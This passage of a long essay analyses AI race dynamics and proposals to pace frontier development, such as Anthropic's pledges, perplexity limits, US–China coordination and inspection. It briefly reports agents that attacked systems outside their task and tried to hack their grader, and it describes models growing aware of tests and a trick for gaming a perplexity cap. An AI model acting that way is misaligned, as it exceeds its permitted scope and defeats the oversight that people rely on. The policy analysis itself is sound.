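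Removing the contest for first place but keeping the free-rider problem closes over 90% of that gap, or 69% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is only 25%. The contest accounts for less of the gap if the free-rider problem is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap in the first case and 44% when the chance of catastrophe is 25%.

These percentages are rough. The 75% comes from another group's scenario, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the developers would race at an assumed speed. But the percentages suggest that the private prize could matter as much as free riding, or more. If so, climate policy that focuses on sharing costs would be an incomplete guide to AI.

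Gan is also less hopeful about one company setting an example. When one developer in the model slows to the pace a common rule would require, the others slow only part of the way, so the risk falls by much less than it would if the rule bound everyone.

### When rivals might hold back anyway

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked whether two selfish firms could slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, the firms can see each other's progress and change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms can therefore practise pacing, which means limiting how fast the most capable AI models improve, but not stopping development.

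When the danger is low enough, racing is the only equilibrium in which firms respond to their current positions. At an intermediate level, the firms may either race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other. When the danger is high enough, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. Faster safety research also favours pacing, because firms then give up less progress by staying within safe limits.

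Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that can hide new capabilities for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong's model suggests the opposite about information. The difference is that firms here can use what they learn to hold each other to a slower pace.

A severe danger could thus do for AI developers what a known threshold did for players in the climate experiments, but only if the developers believe the danger is real. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (September 2026) that leading companies seemed to see a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted to slow down without assurance that the other would too. If that assurance would be enough for both to slow down, they are in a coordination game instead. But companies' statements are weak evidence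 of which game they are in, because a company can easily promise restraint on a condition that may never be met.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that any change to the incentives that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but a change that solves a stag hunt may not solve a prisoner's dilemma. A government that is unsure which of the two games AI developers are playing would therefore be safer with an enforceable rule.

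### Whether safety can be a competitive advantage

Safety may win a developer customers, since businesses don't want an AI system that leaks their data or ignores instructions. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* notes that collective action is generally easier when individual and group interests coincide, and here they partly do. Venkatesh Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, goes further and presents a slower, smoother approach as faster in the end.

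This argument works best for failures that customers can see and blame on one company. A customer has little reason to pay more for a model that slightly lowers the chance of a worldwide catastrophe, because most of the benefit goes to other people. Some research, such as work on making models follow instructions, could both appeal to customers and lower that risk. But if a company delays its best model for a year to study it, competitors can sell theirs in the meantime. Investors may also object. Martin reported that AI stocks fell the week company leaders called for a slowdown.

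### Whether talk of a race creates one

If developers are in a coordination game, telling them that everyone else is racing could make them race. Leaders who say a slowdown is impossible might then help prevent one. Han and colleagues acknowledged that how people talk about an AI race, including how near they say the finish is, might strongly influence what happens, although they left this out of their model.

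The first atomic bomb shows how a mistaken belief about a rival can drive development. The United States feared that Germany would build the bomb first, but the German project was far from success. Albert Einstein had urged the American government to act. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote him as saying later that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

Katja Grace (2023) argued that AI is not a simple arms race and that going slowly may be the best choice even for a single developer. The best choice depends on how much safety a slower pace adds, how far one developer's safety work protects the others, how badly the loser fares, and how rivals react. A developer has little reason to take a large extra risk to win if the loser would share in the benefits of a safe AI and an unsafe AI would kill the winner too.

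If a company gains by racing alone whatever its rivals believe, the word "race" describes its incentives correctly, and better language won't remove them. Talk is most likely to matter in intermediate cases, where a company's choice between racing and restraint depends on what it expects its rivals to do.

### What delay would cost

Slowing AI down also postpones its benefits. Abraham and colleagues cite estimates that AI could be worth $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year to the world economy. Such forecasts are very uncertain, but even a small part of that sum would be a large loss if the danger turned out to be imaginary. Someone who would have lived longer with a medicine that AI helped discover also loses years that later progress can't give back.

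Delay doesn't always reduce the danger either, and the case for it depends on researchers using the extra time well. Gan distinguishes the risk of training a stronger model from the risk of having a model of a given capability in use. Slowing down gives safety research more time to reduce both risks, but it also prolongs exposure to the second. If researchers learned nothing useful in that time, and all the risk came from models already in use, slower development would increase the total risk.

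A slowdown could also be unfair. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of leading companies. Rules on the pace of development would give those companies an interest in keeping newcomers out. In some models, fewer competitors make the race safer, so governments might have to choose between a more open market and a slower race.

### Falling behind a hostile state

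Supporters of racing often argue that a rival government's victory would be worse than the risks of going fast. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out this argument before criticising it. The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks, and assumes that the first state to build one would gain a decisive military advantage.

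In their example, the United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control, so it goes ahead and takes the smaller risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* likewise warns that officials who can't accept falling behind might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

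The reasoning is valid if the 20% is fixed. But if American restraint and an agreement could together reduce it to 5%, the same reasoning would favour holding back. The example also assumes that going ahead removes the danger from China. In a close race, China might still finish first, or either country might cut safety further to stay in front.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind the race make it extremely dangerous. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, the other side might attack data centres before it was built. An AI powerful enough to overcome foreign armies would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and the few people who did control it could overthrow democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both governments should prefer mutual restraint to racing, which makes the situation a coordination game. The worse a race would be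 than restraint, the less each government would need to trust the other before holding back.

This is a good reply to someone who accepts those dangers. It is less effective against a government that believes it can control the technology and win without a war, because that government would still prefer victory to restraint. A state that sees the situation as a coordination game therefore can't safely hold back if its rival would rather try to win.

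Katzke and Futerman also think that inspectors could check compliance without learning too many military secrets, because a superintelligence project would be separate from civilian AI. That may be too hopeful, because a company can use the same chips to serve customers one day and train a more capable model the next. Inspectors would therefore need to know what a data centre was doing as well as where it was.

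## Attempts by companies and states to slow AI together

In June 2026 Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, warned that AI systems might soon design and train their own successors without people directing each step, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic said it would support a pause, but only if several well-funded companies at or near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). Its rival OpenAI took a different position that week, writing that no single company should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments should set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

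Anthropic's condition resembles the minimum-participation clause in a treaty, but it has no numerical threshold. Governments could work out how close the Paris Agreement was to taking effect, whereas an AI company cannot tell whether its own agreement would be enough to trigger Anthropic's pause, so it has little reason to think its contribution would be pivotal.

### The employees' statement

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, senior staff at Google, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

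They wanted governments and companies to have the option to slow down, though they didn't yet ask anyone to use it or promise to slow down themselves. Their reason was that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. It matters in a coordination game, where a company that wants to slow down may keep racing because it doesn't realise that its rivals want to slow down too. A thousand signatures from inside the companies are decent evidence that many people there want to slow down. But the signers gave up little by signing,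 and in a prisoner's dilemma a company would race even if it knew how worried its rivals were.

### Amodei's September essay

Two months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that progress had sped up sharply since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. The agents did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take control of computers across the entire internet.

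He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now an extra year or two of work on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what people intend, could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators much the same access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
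2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The first step is the only one Anthropic promised to take regardless of what others did. The second depends on its rivals and on governments, because competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. The third step is up to states.

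Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. The Accord on Super Intelligence, a White House agreement with AI companies, recommended similar steps for the whole industry, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). OpenAI's leaders were also receptive. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November that he hoped the field could agree on common limits (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

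A company that supports a shared limit doesn't have to do anything until the limit exists, and companies kept releasing new models. Anthropic published the safety report for Claude Opus 5.5 around the end of September, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November. On 20 November, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, found with a model that the company had not yet released. None of this broke a promise, since Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, but outsiders could see no sign of a slowdown.

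### How fast Anthropic was moving

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, had already begun investigating Anthropic in August. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the plausible range as about 1.3 to 3 times. Amodei's company was therefore probably speeding up while he was calling for a slower pace.

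The estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share at less than half. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and some of the extra progress comes from that. In one model that Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to

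(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45.

If AI doubled a company's effective labour and nothing else changed, progress would be about 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubled its computing power for research, progress would be twice as fast, and AI would have contributed only about half of the increase. How much of the increase comes from AI rather than computing power matters for policy, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure how much of the research AI is doing.

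METR also disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold the company had set for itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg's players didn't know where their threshold was until a spin of the wheel settled it for everyone. A company that sets its own threshold and judges whether it has reached it can continue development while experts disagree about whether it has.

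### The promises of November

On 30 November, Amodei outlined laws that would make frontier developers assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The laws would limit both how quickly companies could use AI to improve AI and how fast the frontier as a whole advanced. Anthropic also made two promises that did not depend on anyone else. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports. (Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict a huge amount of text.)

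The wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require, though The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) notes that it could grow over time. It also delays research by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime.

Suppose a new model would make research 20% faster than the old one. In a 14-day wait, researchers using the old model do work that would have taken 11.7 days with the new one, so they lose only 2.3 days.

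| Length of the wait | Time lost if the new model is 20% faster | Time lost if it is twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.3 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 10 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 15 days | 45 days |

The rule therefore has the most effect when a new model is a big improvement, as one would want. But a company that trains a new model every few months would hardly notice losing two days.

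The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared the AI industry to a car speeding through fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to braking from 90 km/h to 50. After the November essay, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure than 50.

Six weeks without pretraining is a larger sacrifice if Anthropic would otherwise have started in November, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it would have been ready. The Kyoto Protocol had a similar problem with Russia and Ukraine, which could meet their targets without cutting emissions. The announcement doesn't seem to have alarmed investors, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, although the price had been volatile since the company went public.

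| | Promised whatever others did | Depended on others | Done by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in June | Nothing | A pause, if several companies in several countries joined | No pause |
| Employees in July | Nothing | Tools for pacing, with US government support | OpenAI proposed one possible tool |
| Amodei in September | Embedded evaluators | Common limits among companies, then among states | Evaluators started work |
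| Amodei in November | A 14-day wait and a six-week delay | Laws that would bind every frontier developer | The delay began |

Some critics doubt that companies will ever do more than this. When Anthropic raised the idea of a pause in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he didn't think it was a genuine call to slow down, and that Amodei probably wanted to keep going at full speed. Both the promises and the suspicion fit the race models, and outsiders can hardly tell whether a chief executive is sincere or bluffing.

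Small steps can still help if they persuade others. In Dannenberg and colleagues' experiment with unknown odds, early contributions were a better predictor of a group's eventual total than its members' proposals were. By that standard, the evaluators and the delay matter more than the essays. In Gan's model of the race, however, rivals slow down only partly in response to one careful developer.

### Using perplexity as a limit

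A shared limit on AI development needs a quantity that all companies can measure. In late November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) treats most of what a model can do as a product of this basic ability to predict.

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, its log-perplexity is

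−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*.

Lower log-perplexity is better. For example, a model that gave two successive tokens probabilities of 50% and 12.5% would have a log-perplexity of 1.39. It would score the same if it had given each of them 25%, so its average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between four equally likely tokens.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures that OpenAI released. The last column converts them to a typical probability, assuming that OpenAI used natural logarithms.

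| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to go below some limit, which he did not specify, until people are better at understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone would be a successor to the current practice of reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He expects this kind of auditing to work less well as models improve, and models to become more aware of when someone is testing them.

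Publishing the figures was useful because it showed competitors how far OpenAI had got. Ajeya Cotra of METR hoped that other companies would follow. The measure also has an advantage over limits on computing power, because it reflects progress from better methods as well as from more chips.

But a limit on perplexity would be an agreed line, not a known threshold for disaster. Pachocki acknowledged he didn't know what abilities would appear between 0.68 and 0.70. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said nobody had predicted which abilities would fall where on the scale. In the climate experiments, a known threshold worked because the group lost everything if it fell one chip short. A company that reached 0.69 when the limit was 0.70 would hardly change the danger, so the limit alone gives it no selfish reason to stop. The 2°C target for warming has the same weakness.

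### Comparing companies and catching cheats

One difficulty is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each giving it a total log-probability of −1,000. If one splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, their log-perplexities are 0.77 and 0.56. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit.

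OpenAI staff replied that this would be easy to correct. One could, for instance, measure the score per character of text. Companies would also need to test their models on the same passages. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies catastrophic risks, worried that part of the improvement in OpenAI's graph came from how the company measured it. OpenAI admits that it used little unseen text.

Cheating could be harder to deal with. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to the first Z in the test, making its perplexity infinite, so it would look useless by this measure. Auditors would spot this trick at once, but they might miss subtler ones. Some cases would also be unclear, such as a company switching from training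 its models to predict the next token to training them on a different task.

Larsen and colleagues think that competent auditors with access to training methods and data could catch the worst abuses. Pachocki does not say in the proposal who the auditors would be.

### What a limit on pretraining would leave out

After pretraining, companies train a model further, for example by rewarding it for solving problems. Perplexity measures only the first stage, so it can miss a lot of progress. On OpenAI's own graph, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4 have similar scores, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and could do far more.

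Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated how fast models would keep improving under a cap. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so Ivanov could measure perplexity directly, after correcting for differences in tokens. The study used the perplexity and release dates of 19 reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to predict their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability.

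Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. About 52% of the usual progress (margin of error 35% to 75%) therefore continued with no change in perplexity. The type of text made little difference, which partly addresses the concern that OpenAI had tested its models on computer code just as companies were training them on more of it.

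If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it does. Companies under a cap would probably move money and researchers into the later stages of training, which could make progress there faster than the estimate suggests. Progress there could also slow if later training eventually needs better pretrained models.

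Larsen and colleagues fear that further training may already be enough to turn today's pretrained models into AI researchers better than any human. They also point out that during a cap, companies would keep discovering better methods without using them in new models. Someone could steal these methods, or a company could break the agreement and use them to quickly reach where it would have been without the cap. In the slowdown game, the private gain from racing alone would therefore grow for as long as the others kept their word, and if it grew large enough, no amount of trust would hold the agreement together.

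They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, because other rules could follow once companies had accepted the first. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman preferred limiting the computing power companies can use, or making them wait before deploying new models. Davidmanheim would start by stopping all training until companies agreed on the rules.

A ceiling and a speed limit also affect the leader differently. Suppose one company is six months ahead of the next, and both accept a ceiling at the leader's current level for a year. The second company would catch up after six months. If both instead had to improve at half their normal speed, the gap in ability would stay the same. A leader therefore has reason to favour speed limits, and those behind it have reason to favour ceilings.

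### The United States and China

An agreement among American companies would leave out their Chinese competitors. Amodei considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. As a third step, he proposes that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its restrictions on chip exports.

The United States and China have agreed on a few principles. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

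During Xi's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. A hotline can stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, and shared reports could help both sides agree on how serious the danger is. But the hotline doesn't require either country to slow down, and two months later Amodei still described coordination with China as a goal. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but didn't agree on their first limits on nuclear missiles until 1972.

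American chip controls both help and hinder an agreement to slow AI. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. If the controls keep Chinese developers behind, American companies can slow down for a while without losing their lead. A rival that lacks chips also can't easily rush ahead in secret, and Washington could offer more chips in return for an agreement.

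A country could escape the ozone treaty's trade restrictions by joining the treaty, but the chip controls apply to China whether or not its companies are careful, so they give it no reason to join a pacing agreement. They also encourage chipmaking in China and the smuggling of foreign chips, and inspectors would find it harder to count chips from either source. Beijing may also see a proposal to slow down together as a way to make its disadvantage permanent, especially if the controls stay in place.

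Washington could make its controls on chip sales depend on buyers' conduct, for example by allowing more sales to data centres that accept inspectors. It would then have to trust the inspectors to detect whether anyone was using the chips for weapons or a secret training run.

### What inspectors would have to see

In June, Anthropic suggested arms control as a loose model, pointing to agreements on intermediate-range missiles. The best known is the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. Their inspectors watched the destruction of almost 2,700 missiles and were stationed permanently outside one missile plant in each country. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States left after accusing Russia of cheating.

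Missiles are objects, so inspectors could count them. A pacing agreement would have to cover an activity as well.

| What inspectors would check | How they could do it | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Track sales from the few companies that make advanced ones, and check where the chips are | Smuggling, existing stocks and domestic production |
| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity use and visits | The building looks the same whatever the chips are doing |
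| Training runs | Records of what the chips computed, and saved copies of the model | Later stages of training can resemble ordinary use |
| Algorithms | Access to code, experiments and staff | New methods leave no physical trace and are easy to copy |

Large data centres are hard to hide. If each chip needs about a kilowatt, including cooling, 100,000 of them draw 100 megawatts, as much as a small city. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on, so that inspectors could check whether the snapshots matched the company's account of its training. This would work only if the inspectors knew about nearly all the chips.

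Pretraining is probably the easiest stage to detect, because companies usually do it with many thousands of closely connected chips. Later training, which a perplexity limit doesn't cover, would be harder for inspectors to detect. A model may spend most of that stage attempting problems, which looks much like answering customers' questions and can take place in several data centres at once.

Algorithms are the weakest point of an agreement to slow AI. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a company that obeyed a fixed limit on computing power could, after two years, train a model that would have needed eight times as much at the start. Scientists detected the secret production of CFC-11 by measuring the gas in the atmosphere, but a better training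 method is harder to detect because it can stay inside one company or leave with someone who remembers it.

Amodei's embedded evaluators matter because people who can read internal messages and talk to staff may notice things that satellites can't detect. METR's investigation is the best test so far of how this might work, and it went only partly well. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

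*OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic also did not let METR assess how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Inspectors would need something like this information to check the 14-day promise, which forbids using a new model for capability research but allows using it for safety research.

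Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Bank supervisors have legal powers, though, and a bank can't tell them which accounts to skip. Without such powers, evaluators may confirm only that a company kept the promises it wanted them to check. A company would find it harder to refuse an evaluator working for a government, but a foreign company might reasonably regard them as a spy.

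### People who don't want a slowdown

Some people oppose slowing AI at all. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in 2023 that slowing AI would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented. In February 2025 the US vice-president, J. D. Vance, told an international summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed.

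Others would like a slowdown but don't expect one. A Council on Foreign Relations article describes Anthropic's June proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control and expresses doubt that the race can slow.

The two groups call for different responses. A pessimist might join if enough others did, so evidence that rivals were slowing down could persuade them. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary sees restraint as pure loss, so assurances about rivals won't change their mind. If such a person runs a company whose participation is essential, the others need a law or a penalty to bring it in. To bring in an essential government led by such a person, they need better evidence of the danger or some other benefit to offer.

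### Which conditions these attempts meet

Groups have dealt best with other shared dangers when they agreed on a threshold, could see each other's efforts, put those who stayed out at a disadvantage, and could succeed with only a few parties.

| | Agreed threshold | Effort others can see | Penalty for staying out | Essential parties on board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | None | Partly, where the company allows it | None | Anthropic, with the White House accord encouraging the rest |
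| The 14-day wait and the delay | None | Only with evaluators inside | None | Anthropic alone |
| Perplexity limit | A measure, but no number | Yes, if auditors check the scores | None | No agreement yet |
| US–China hotline | None | Incidents that a government chooses to report | None | Both governments, but only for reporting |

The lack of penalties is the most serious gap, and for American companies also the easiest to fill. Unlike the parties to the Paris Agreement, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have a government above them. Congress could fine a developer that ignored a speed limit or refused to admit evaluators, without needing the developer's consent. If the companies fail to slow down together, domestic politics will be a better explanation than the lack of an enforcer, as with much of climate policy.

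The main advantage of an agreement between states is that few of them are essential to it. If the American and Chinese governments can each control their own companies, an agreement between them would cover most frontier AI development. Nordhaus found that treaties between two or three identical countries were stable even without penalties, although the countries he modeled weren't competing for a prize.

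That advantage may not last. As better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability, more companies and countries will be able to build systems that only a few can build today. At Ho and colleagues' rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips now would need about 12,500 in two years. An agreement that started with a few members would have to keep adding others, as the ozone treaty did, and give each newcomer a reason to join.
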